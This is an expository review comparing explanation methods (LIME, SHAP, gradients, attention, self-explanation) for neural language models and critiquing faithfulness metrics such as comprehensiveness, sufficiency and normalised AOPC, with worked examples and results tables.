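# Comparing Explanation Methods Across Neural Language Models

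## Explanations, models and measures

Explanation methods for neural language models try to show why a model gave a particular output. Some score the words of the input by their influence. Others test whether an idea behind the words changed the answer, trace the parts of the network that produced it, or ask the model to explain itself. A language model computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can see the reason for an output just by reading them. Every method therefore gives an approximation, and two methods often give different ones for the same output. Researchers compare methods to find out which approximations to trust. Comparing methods across different models is harder, because a method that runs easily on a small open classifier may be impossible to run on a commercial chatbot.

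### The models

All the models here work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and computes its output from these embeddings. A classifier maps the whole input to a probability for each of a few fixed labels, say 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". A generating model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A classifier's answer therefore has one obvious probability to explain, while a generated paragraph has hundreds, each dependent on the tokens before it.

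The oldest designs in these comparisons are convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over windows of neighbouring words, and recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a text word by word and carry a running state along. The newer ones are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets the representation of each token draw on those of other tokens. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort transformers into three types:

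- Encoder models such as BERT draw on the words to both sides of each token and suit classification.
- Decoder models such as Llama draw only on earlier tokens and generate text from left to right.
- Encoder-decoder models such as T5 join an encoder for the input to a decoder that writes the output.

The models also differ in size and use. BERT-like models usually have at most a billion parameters (adjustable weights), and researchers fine-tune them on labelled examples of one task. Users steer the larger models with a written prompt, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explainability for Large Language Models*. Outsiders can use many of the largest models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, only through a company's interface, which accepts and returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities.

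### One sentence, several explanations

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) examines the explanations ChatGPT writes for its own answers. One of its examples is a line from a film review, "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", which we will also use to illustrate the other kinds of explanation.

An attribution method gives each word or token a score for its influence on the output. The plainest one, occlusion, deletes a word $w$ from the input $x$ and records how far the model's score $f$ falls:

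$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

Occlusion is a perturbation method, which means it changes the input and measures the effect on the output. If removing "rare" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.85, then "rare" scores 0.10. Occlusion can underrate words that can stand in for one another. If "entertainment" is removed, "education" may keep the probability high, and vice versa, so both look unimportant.

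LIME deals with this by removing several words at once. It makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_w \sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - w \cdot z_i\big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

Here $z_i$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words copy $x_i$ still contains, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $R$ penalises complicated solutions. The fitted coefficients $w$ are the word scores. The linear model is a local surrogate, which imitates the explained model only near this sentence. SHAP, a related method, averages what a word adds across all subsets of the other words. An eight-word sentence has 256 versions, and each further word doubles the number, so in practice SHAP software estimates the average.

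Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each token's embedding, without deleting any tokens. A large derivative at "rare" means that a slight shift in that embedding would change the output a lot. Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, accumulates derivatives along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one, though Zhao and colleagues note that the criteria for choosing the reference remain unclear. Attention weights provide a heat map with less computation, since a transformer calculates them anyway. But after the first layer, the representation at "entertainment" already contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily reflect attention to the word itself.

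A concept effect is the effect of an idea, rather than a word, on the model's output. Rewriting the sentence as "Offers that rare combination of tedium and education" changes how entertaining the review says the film is and leaves the rest unchanged. The rewritten sentence is a counterfactual, and the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions estimates the concept's effect. The concept may be something that no single word expresses, such as the reviewer's opinion of the acting.

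Explanations by internal components are attempts to describe the computation inside the network. A researcher might record the activity of one attention unit on a sentence, replace it with the unit's activity on a hostile review, and check whether the model's answer flips. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task.

A self-explanation is the model's own account of its answer. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to score every word of a review from −1 to 1 and then classify the review. For one review, it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to everything else, then answered "positive" with a confidence of 1. Self-explanations are more often ordinary prose, and researchers also treat a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, as an explanation. The order of answer and explanation can matter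 a good deal. For another review, which praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT scored "conflicted" at −0.5 when the scores came before the answer and at 0.8 when they came after. Huang and colleagues therefore treat ChatGPT under each prompt as a different explained model, because the output depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

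ChatGPT's scores for the first sentence look sensible because they highlight the words a person would pick, but those words may not have influenced the model's answer. The standard terms for this distinction come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

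Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, which a judge then relies on. They also show that a user study can easily miss this problem, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of practical help as a separate quality, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor human-marked "correct" words can measure faithfulness.

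Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of whether an explanation matches that reasoning relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.

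The assumption about two models is a problem for any comparison across architectures, because it counts against a method that explains an LSTM and BERT differently when both predict "positive". The two networks may well have reached that prediction in different ways, and a faithful method should then explain them differently. The independence assumption is also problematic, as the earlier example of "entertainment" and "education" showed. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment, and accept that a method may be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not for others.

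### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common faithfulness measures follow from the idea that removing important words should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave them a standard form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words an explanation marks as important. Then:

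$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the marked words are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier gives the film sentence a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and an attribution method marks "rare", "entertainment" and "education". Without those words, the input reads "Offers that combination of and" and the probability falls to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The three words alone get 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A worse method might mark "that", "of" and "and". Removing those words leaves 0.94, for a comprehensiveness of 0.01, and keeping only them gives 0.50, for a sufficiency of 0.45. Either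 measure is negative when removing words makes the model more confident. The shortened sentences are ungrammatical, and a model's response to such out-of-distribution inputs may not reflect how it processes the original.

ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens. On these reviews, DeYoung and colleagues explained a single classifier, BERT with an LSTM on top. They averaged both measures over several amounts of removed or retained text, and scored agreement with the human annotators by how highly each method ranked the words the annotators had marked.

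| Method | Agreement with annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On these reviews, ranking the methods by human agreement gives the exact reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. LIME agrees with people barely more than random scores do, but it scores best on faithfulness, though its lead over attention on sufficiency is too small to mean much. DeYoung and colleagues included the random row because the values depend on the model being explained, so 0.187 means little without a baseline from the same model.

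### Three questions that look alike

The table shows only which method is best on this model. A reader might also want to know which of several models a given method explains best, or whether a ranking of methods found on one model holds on another. These questions need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse, as the ERASER results show.

Another dataset, Evidence Inference, consists of long articles about clinical trials. BERT could not handle their length, so DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM on fixed word vectors. The gradient method then had the highest comprehensiveness of the three, at 0.046, compared with 0.006 for LIME and −0.002 for attention. LIME had led on film reviews. The cause of the different ranking is unclear because both the texts and the model changed, and the new classifier performed poorly (an F1 score of 0.429, against 0.970 on film reviews). Isolating the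 model's effect would require a study that changed only the model and kept the texts and the method of removing words fixed.

Every method will score low on a model whose confidence hardly changes no matter what is deleted, so LIME's drop from 0.187 to 0.006 also does not show that it explains the LSTM less faithfully.

Explanation methods can also score too similarly to rank. Huang and colleagues ran occlusion, LIME and self-explanation on ChatGPT for 100 review sentences. When the explanation came before the answer, the methods scored 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 on comprehensiveness, and none was best on all five faithfulness measures. The gaps between methods are usually much larger on ordinary classifiers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the measures may no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones on such a model, or that all three methods may be mediocre and a better one was not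 tested.

The wider literature has the same confounding of method and model. The overview by Palikhe and colleagues lists LIME with BERT, circuit discovery with GPT-2 Small, and trained self-explanation with T5. The list doesn't show whether a method suits an architecture or whether researchers just tried it there first.

### What each method needs from the model

The choice of explanation method is often limited by access to the model. In *ICX360*, a software toolkit for explaining language models, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) distinguish access to text alone, to output probabilities, and to the model's internals, such as gradients and attention weights. Of the seven toolkits they compared, only their own and SHAP worked through a company's interface.

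| Kind of explanation | What it needs | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights | No |
| Attention | Internal attention weights | No |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | A numerical score for each altered input | Only with a substitute for the score |
| Concept effects | Outputs for rewritten inputs | Yes, if the answers can be compared |
| Internal components | Weights and internal activity | No |
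| Self-explanation | A model that can write | Yes |

A study that compares gradients with self-explanations on the same model needs a generative model with open weights, such as Llama. A BERT classifier cannot write explanations, and researchers cannot access a commercial model's gradients.

Access to output probabilities varies between companies and over time. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that some interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, perhaps five, with cut-offs that vary by provider. If deleting a word pushes the original answer out of the top five, its new probability is missing and the exact fall cannot be calculated. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Gemini and Claude among the models that gave no probabilities. For the GPT-5 series, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message saying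 that reasoning models do not support output probabilities.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can use several substitutes, and each changes what the resulting number means. Huang and colleagues treated the confidence ChatGPT stated in its reply as a probability. Repeated sampling comes closer to the model's actual probability. The same prompt is run $m$ times, and the share of runs that produce a given token estimates its probability, which takes $m$ times the computation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, instead measure how similar the text generated from an altered input is to the original output. They call a function that turns text into a number this way a scalarizer, and some of their scalarizers gave attributions close to those from the model's real probabilities.

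The computation required limits all of this. LIME's standard software makes 5,000 altered copies of the input per explanation. Huang and colleagues cut that to an average of 183, but each sentence still took about 20 minutes. For generated text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes perturbation as prohibitively resource-intensive.

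*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids most calls to the closed model by taking a fixed output from it and using a smaller open model to compute how strongly each part of the input supports that output. The scores come from the smaller model's probabilities, so testing whether they are faithful to the closed model still requires running the closed model on altered inputs.

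## Six attribution techniques on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

ERASER did not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the texts. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) did so in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on each of three datasets and ran the same six attribution techniques on all nine combinations. Because two training runs of one network can produce quite different weights, they trained five copies of each model from different random starting points. They also kept five untrained copies of each.

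| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Tokens people marked | BERT F1 | CNN F1 | LSTM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another? | 27 | 5 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.793 |
| Film reviews | Sentiment | 835 | 56 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.567 |
| Tweets | Sentiment | 21 | 10 | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.727 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that here gives every label equal weight. The LSTM barely learned the film reviews, which matters later.

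Three of the techniques, occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling, work by altering the input. Shapley value sampling estimates SHAP-style averages from a limited number of random alterations. The other three use gradients. Saliency is the plain gradient, InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients wherever the network contains a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. A gradient method produces one number for every dimension of a token's embedding, often hundreds of them, which must be combined into a single score. Atanasova and colleagues tried two common ways of doing this, the mean and the L2 norm (the length of the vector the numbers form), which brought the total to nine variants.

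### The five properties

*Agreement with human rationales*, another name for plausibility, measures how highly a method ranks the words that people marked as reasons for the correct label. Suppose annotators marked "rare" and "entertainment" in the earlier film sentence, and a method ranks "rare" first, "combination" second and "entertainment" third. Average precision takes, at each marked word in the ranking, the share of words so far that people marked. Here the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average to 0.83. The study reports the mean over all texts. Random scores get 0.573 on tweets, where people marked about half the tokens, and 0.079 on film reviews. The best variant on BERT gets 0.774 on tweets and 0.193 on film reviews.

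*Confidence indication* measures how well the word scores predict the model's confidence. A method can score each word separately for every possible label. When the model is confident in "positive", some words should score much higher for "positive" than for the other labels, and when its confidence is low, the gaps should be small. A logistic regression predicts the model's confidence from these gaps, and the measure is its average error. BERT is confident so often that the regression learned to predict the average, so the researchers also repeated the test with low-confidence cases sampled more often. On e-SNLI, the error was then 0.158 for Shapley sampling and 0.276 for random scores. Methods that alter the input did best on this property, as one would expect, since they compute their scores from changes in confidence.

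For *faithfulness*, the researchers masked words in order of importance, a tenth of the text at a time, and recomputed F1 on the whole test set at each step:

$$\text{area} = \int_0^{100} F_1\big(M(X^{\omega,i})\big)\,di$$

Here $X^{\omega,i}$ is the test set after masking the top $i$ per cent of words according to method $\omega$. The paper's formula gives the area of the *fall* in F1, for which higher would be better, but in the results lower is better, which fits an area under F1 itself. If that is the measure used, a value of 37 means that F1 averaged about 0.37 along the curve. Unlike comprehensiveness, this measure reflects changes in the predicted labels but not in their probabilities.

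On e-SNLI, masking in random order gives an area of 56.05. InputXGradient with the L2 norm gives the best result for each model: 37.05 on BERT, 31.55 on the CNN and 37.95 on the LSTM. L2 gradients also give the best values on film reviews, but these are 49.05 for BERT and 49.04 for the CNN, against 49.26 for random order. No method clearly beat chance at finding the important words in long reviews on either model.

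*Rationale consistency* compares two copies of the same architecture on the same text. If their internal activity is similar, their explanations should be similar too. For each text $x_i$, the researchers measured the distance between the activations of models $M_s$ and $M_p$ and the distance between their word scores, then correlated the two:

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\big(D_{\text{act}}(M_s,M_p,x_i),\; D_{\text{expl}}(M_s,M_p,x_i)\big)$$

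Spearman's correlation compares rankings, so the two distances need not rise in proportion. The untrained copies provide pairs of models that process a text very differently. The test adapts Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption about two models by comparing activations instead of predictions, which avoids the problem of two networks reaching the same answer in different ways. It still assumes that similar activations mean similar reasoning. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME had the highest correlation, at 0.519. For the CNN on film reviews, LIME reached 0.584, but random scores reached 0.426, so most of LIME's correlation there cannot come from the quality of its explanations.

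*Dataset consistency* applies the same idea to pairs of texts on one model. The researchers took the 2,000 pairs with the greatest word overlap and another 2,000 at random. Correlations were mostly weak. For the CNN on tweets, the correlations for all nine variants fell between −0.10 and 0.04. The weak results may be partly because subtracting the scores of two different texts can pair unrelated words.

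### The combined scores

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and averaged them. These are the results on e-SNLI:

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.166 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.460 | 0.606 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.571 | 0.759 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.772 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
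| Saliency, L2 | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| InputXGradient, mean | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.403 | 0.492 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 | 0.782 | 0.875 | 0.805 |

A gradient variant came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset. LIME came first in two of them, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets. Gradient methods also take little computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as much as Saliency, a gradient method.

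The average is a rough guide, though, because it gives agreement with people as much weight as faithfulness. A method can therefore rank higher by highlighting sensible words. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.517 and beat four of the nine variants.

### Turning a gradient into one score

Two versions of the same technique can score very differently. On BERT, InputXGradient scores 0.364 with the mean and 0.796 with the L2 norm, a bigger difference than the one between LIME and occlusion. If $u_1,\dots,u_d$ are the numbers for one token, then

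$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^2}$$

If one token has the values 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.5 and another has 0.1 four times, their means are 0 and 0.1, so the second token ranks higher by mean. Their L2 norms are about 1.01 and 0.2, so the first token ranks much higher by L2 norm.

Atanasova and colleagues conjectured that the mean smooths out differences because it averages so many values. A better explanation seems to be that positive and negative values cancel out. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) tested the same choice on two multilingual transformers. It measures faithfulness without deleting words, by correlating a method's scores for an English text with its scores for the matching words in a translation. InputXGradient got 0.059 with the mean and 0.720 with the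 L2 norm, but Saliency got 0.568 and 0.566. The paper's version of Saliency takes absolute values before averaging, so nothing can cancel. If averaging many values were the problem, the mean should have lowered Saliency's score too.

The 2020 results fit this account. BERT has no ReLUs in its main layers, so Guided Backpropagation has almost nothing to discard and should produce the same gradients as Saliency. With the L2 norm, both methods have a faithfulness area of 38.01 on e-SNLI. With the mean, Saliency has a combined score of 0.772 and Guided Backpropagation has 0.468. Taking absolute values for Saliency would explain the difference, and Captum, a library of attribution methods, does this by default.

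However, the sign carries information. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) defines *gradient times input* as the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is the mean version of InputXGradient multiplied by $d$. It estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero, and it is negative for words that count against the label. An L2 norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. This matters for confidence indication, where the ranking of the two versions reverses. For the CNN on film reviews, in the test with more low-confidence cases, the error is 0.071 with the mean and 0.160 with the L2 norm, and the L2 result is no better than that of random scores.

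In principle, the signed version should also do well on the masking test, because it ranks supporting words first and opposing words last. On BERT with e-SNLI it did no better than random order (56.98 against 56.05), so the estimate is probably too noisy there to be useful. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gives another reason not to treat the L2 norm as the standard choice. In its tests, configurations that earlier work had dismissed sometimes beat the supposedly better ones at exposing lexical shortcuts, which are individual words that a classifier has wrongly learned to rely on.

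### Is a simpler network easier to explain?

Atanasova and colleagues report that on e-SNLI the CNN had the highest faithfulness for seven of the nine variants, but the figures in their appendix give it the lowest area under the curve for only six. On tweets the CNN has the lowest area for four variants. On film reviews the LSTM has the lowest area for all nine, but its F1 is only 0.567, compared with 0.363 for an untrained LSTM. Its curve therefore starts low and has little room to fall, so almost any ranking of the words would produce a small area. Raw removal scores cannot rank models anyway, because removing any words affects some models more than others.

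The researchers suggest that the CNN is easier to explain because it is simple and has relatively few units, whereas the LSTM is recurrent and BERT is very large. They did not test this. The CNN differs from BERT in size, design and training, since BERT started from a pretrained network and the CNN only from pretrained word vectors. A test would have to vary the size while keeping the design and training the same.

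In *DUTRUST*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) came closer to that. They compared an LSTM with three Chinese transformers: ERNIE-base, ERNIE-large, and SKEP, which has extra training on sentiment. They built 1,502 pairs of Chinese texts, each an original and an edited version, and explained the models with integrated gradients, attention and LIME. They concluded that simpler architectures have more faithful explanations and that attention is the most faithful method.

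Both conclusions rest on MAP, one of their two faithfulness measures. It differs from the score of the same name in the 2020 study. Their MAP compares a method's word rankings for the original and the edited text. At each depth $i$, it takes the share of the edited text's top $i$ words that are also among the original's top $i$, then averages these shares over all depths. Their other measure, New_P, is the percentage of texts in which the highlighted words alone keep the predicted label and removing them changes it.

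| Model | Attention: MAP | Attention: New_P | LIME: MAP | LIME: New_P | Integrated gradients: MAP | Integrated gradients: New_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.8 | 21.7 | 59.4 | 22.3 | 59.6 | 26.0 |
| ERNIE-base | 65.1 | 18.8 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 26.2 |
| ERNIE-large | 64.6 | 17.7 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| SKEP | 60.7 | 21.2 | 43.8 | 34.8 | 30.5 | 24.5 |

Attention ranks first on MAP and last on New_P for all four models. The preference for simple networks also depends on the metric. With LIME, MAP falls from the LSTM to ERNIE-base to ERNIE-large, while New_P rises from 22.3 to 35.0 to 39.4. The comparison between the two ERNIE models comes closest to isolating the effect of size. On New_P, the larger one does better with LIME and slightly worse with the other two methods.

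MAP measures stability, so a method that always ranked words in dictionary order would do well on it, whatever the model computed. MAP can also penalise a faithful method, because some of the edits change the meaning. In one pair, a shop full of "green plants and flowers" becomes a shop full of flies and mosquitoes, and the correct label changes from positive to negative, so the explanation should change too. In 774 of the 1,502 pairs, the edit replaces a plain expression of sentiment with an indirect one, such as a metaphor, so the two texts may share few of the words that matter.

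### Larger encoders, other criteria

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared models of different sizes within one broad family, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, through BERT-base, BERT-large and XLM-R large to DeBERTa-xlarge, with a reported 1.5 billion. They ran LIME, SHAP, InputXGradient, attention and two techniques new to this report. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. Grad-CAM weights internal activations by their gradients. They used film reviews and tweets, and did not test how removing words affected the prediction.

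LIME performed best on human agreement in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, reaching 0.9685 for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews. Attention performed best on robustness and consistency in all ten. LRP performed best on contrastivity in eight of the ten, but LIME did better on BERT-base.

The human agreement score shares its name with the 2020 score but is much stricter, because a word counts only if the method and the annotators give it exactly the same rank. In an example from the paper, both pick the same five words and differ only in the order of the last two, and the score is 0.6. The 2020 measure would give 1, since all five marked words come first. For InputXGradient on BERT-base and tweets, Mersha and colleagues report 0.0965, while Atanasova and colleagues reported 0.620 with the mean and 0.774 with the L2 norm. The human annotations also differed, as Mersha and colleagues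 had three machine-learning experts annotate 100 texts from each dataset. Under the stricter rule, LIME's 0.9685 would mean it reproduced the experts' order almost perfectly in nearly every review, which is hard to reconcile with its modest agreement scores in 2020.

Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small edit to the text, and lower values are better. The formula does not rescale the scores, so it favours methods that produce small numbers. Attention weights over a text add up to 1, so two sets of them can differ by at most 2 in total, or 0.01 per word in a 200-word review. Attention's results on film reviews run from 0.0020 to 0.0073, which could be quite unstable relative to that maximum. On 20-word tweets the maximum is 0.1 and attention never exceeds 0.0051, so it does seem stable there. All six methods were less robust on DeBERTa-xlarge than on TinyBERT, which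 agrees with the fall in MAP that Wang and colleagues saw in larger models.

Consistency is designed like rationale consistency, but uses attention weights instead of activations. It correlates differences between two models' attention weights with differences between their explanations. When the explanation *is* the attention weights, this correlates a quantity with itself, so attention scores 0.9999 on every model and both datasets. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, explicitly describes the measure as alignment with the model's attention patterns. Grad-CAM's scores are odder, at between −0.83 and −0.97. Taken literally, they mean that the more two models' attention differs, the more alike their Grad-CAM explanations are. The papers list cosine similarity among the possible distance measures,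 and using a similarity for one set of differences and a distance for the other would flip the sign.

Contrastivity measures how much the word scores for one label differ from those for another, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A transformer computes its attention weights before it predicts a label, so they can hardly differ between labels, and attention ranked last on this measure for every model.

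### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

| Study | Property | What it measures | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Faithfulness | F1 after masking the top words | L2 gradients |
| Wang and colleagues | Faithfulness (New_P) | Effect of keeping or removing the top words on the label | LIME; integrated gradients on the LSTM |
| Wang and colleagues | Faithfulness (MAP) | Stability of the word ranking after edits | Attention |
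| Mersha and colleagues | Robustness | Stability of the word scores after edits | Attention |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Rationale consistency | Match with differences in activations | Varies by model and dataset |
| Mersha and colleagues | Consistency | Match with differences in attention weights | Attention |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest when we group them by what they measure. Attention performs best in both stability tests, which cover two languages, eight transformers and an LSTM, whether the researchers call the property faithfulness or robustness. It also performs best in the test that uses attention as the reference, but not in the one removal test that included it.

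The two removal tests still disagree about whether LIME or gradients perform better. L2 gradients beat LIME in Atanasova and colleagues' 2020 study, while Wang and colleagues found that LIME beat integrated gradients on all three Chinese transformers, by 39.4 to 24.1 on ERNIE-large. The studies differ in language, in gradient method and in how much text they removed. Wang and colleagues removed a fixed share of about 29 per cent, while Atanasova and colleagues varied the share from none to all. How the gradient's dimensions are combined may matter as much as any of these differences. Wang and colleagues do not say how they combined them for integrated gradients, and in Zaman and Belinkov's tests that choice alone moved the method's score from 0.188 to 0.610.

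## Why removal scores from different models are not comparable

Atanasova and colleagues took the CNN's low scores after masking as a sign that a simple network is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normalized AOPC* that such comparisons can mislead even when every explanation is perfect. Each model has its own highest and lowest attainable score on each text, and these limits depend on how the model uses the words, not on the quality of the explanation.

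### The area over the perturbation curve

A single comprehensiveness score depends on how many words the explanation marks. To avoid that choice, researchers remove the words one at a time and average the fall in the model's score over all the steps. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x)-f\big(p(x,r_{1:i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $x$ is an input of $N$ words and $r$ is the order of removal. The perturbation operator $p$ deletes, masks or replaces the first $i$ words in $r$. On a plot of the model's score against the number of words removed, AOPC corresponds to the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the starting score.

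Comprehensiveness is the AOPC for removing words from most to least important, and sufficiency is the AOPC for removing them in the reverse order. Removing the least important words first leaves the most important ones, so this sufficiency score is ERASER's sufficiency averaged over every possible number of kept words.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same formula, so they have the same highest and lowest possible scores on a text. The highest AOPC that any removal order can reach is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. For the lowest AOPC, the reverse is true.

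### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two linear models of four features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1.0 when all four features are present. Removing a feature lowers the output by exactly its weight, so the weights are perfect attributions. Comprehensiveness removes the features in the order $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$ in the first model and $x_3, x_4, x_2, x_1$ in the second.

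| Features removed | Fall in $f_1$ | Fall in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Removing the features in the reverse order gives falls of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for $f_1$ and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for $f_2$. The sufficiencies are therefore 0.50 and 0.35. $f_2$ does better on both measures only because most of its output depends on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but think researchers should measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions (how evenly they are spread).

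### Interactions between words

Real models also combine words, which moves the limits again. Two more toy models use logical operations:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

An OR pair ($\lor$) counts if either feature is present. For example, either "entertainment" or "education" might be enough to keep a review positive. An AND pair ($\land$) counts only if both features are present, as with "not" and "bad" in "not bad".

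In the OR model, removing $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is also removed. Removing these two first gives the highest average comprehensiveness, 0.6, with falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. Removing one feature of each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair, gives the lowest average, with falls of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0. In the AND model, removing $x_1$ immediately causes a fall of 0.7 and removing $x_3$ causes the other 0.3, so the highest average is 0.925.

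| Model | Lowest attainable AOPC | Highest attainable AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (linear, spread out) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ (linear, concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the AND model gets a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than the score of the best possible explanation of the OR model. On sufficiency, every explanation of the OR model scores better than every explanation of the AND model. The choice of measure therefore determines which model seems better explained.

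### Rescaling between the limits

The proposed correction, normalised AOPC, gives a score's position between the two limits for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, as perfect explanations should. The formula follows the paper's Algorithm 1 rather than its printed equation, which mistakenly subtracts the upper limit in the numerator and would make every score 1 lower. The misprint remains in the later published version (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025).

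A normalised score can still be hard to interpret, because a single ranking of the words may not be able to achieve both the best sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness. Suppose an explanation of the OR model ranks the features $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$. Its sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0.325, and both normalise to 0, which is the best possible score for sufficiency but the worst possible for comprehensiveness.

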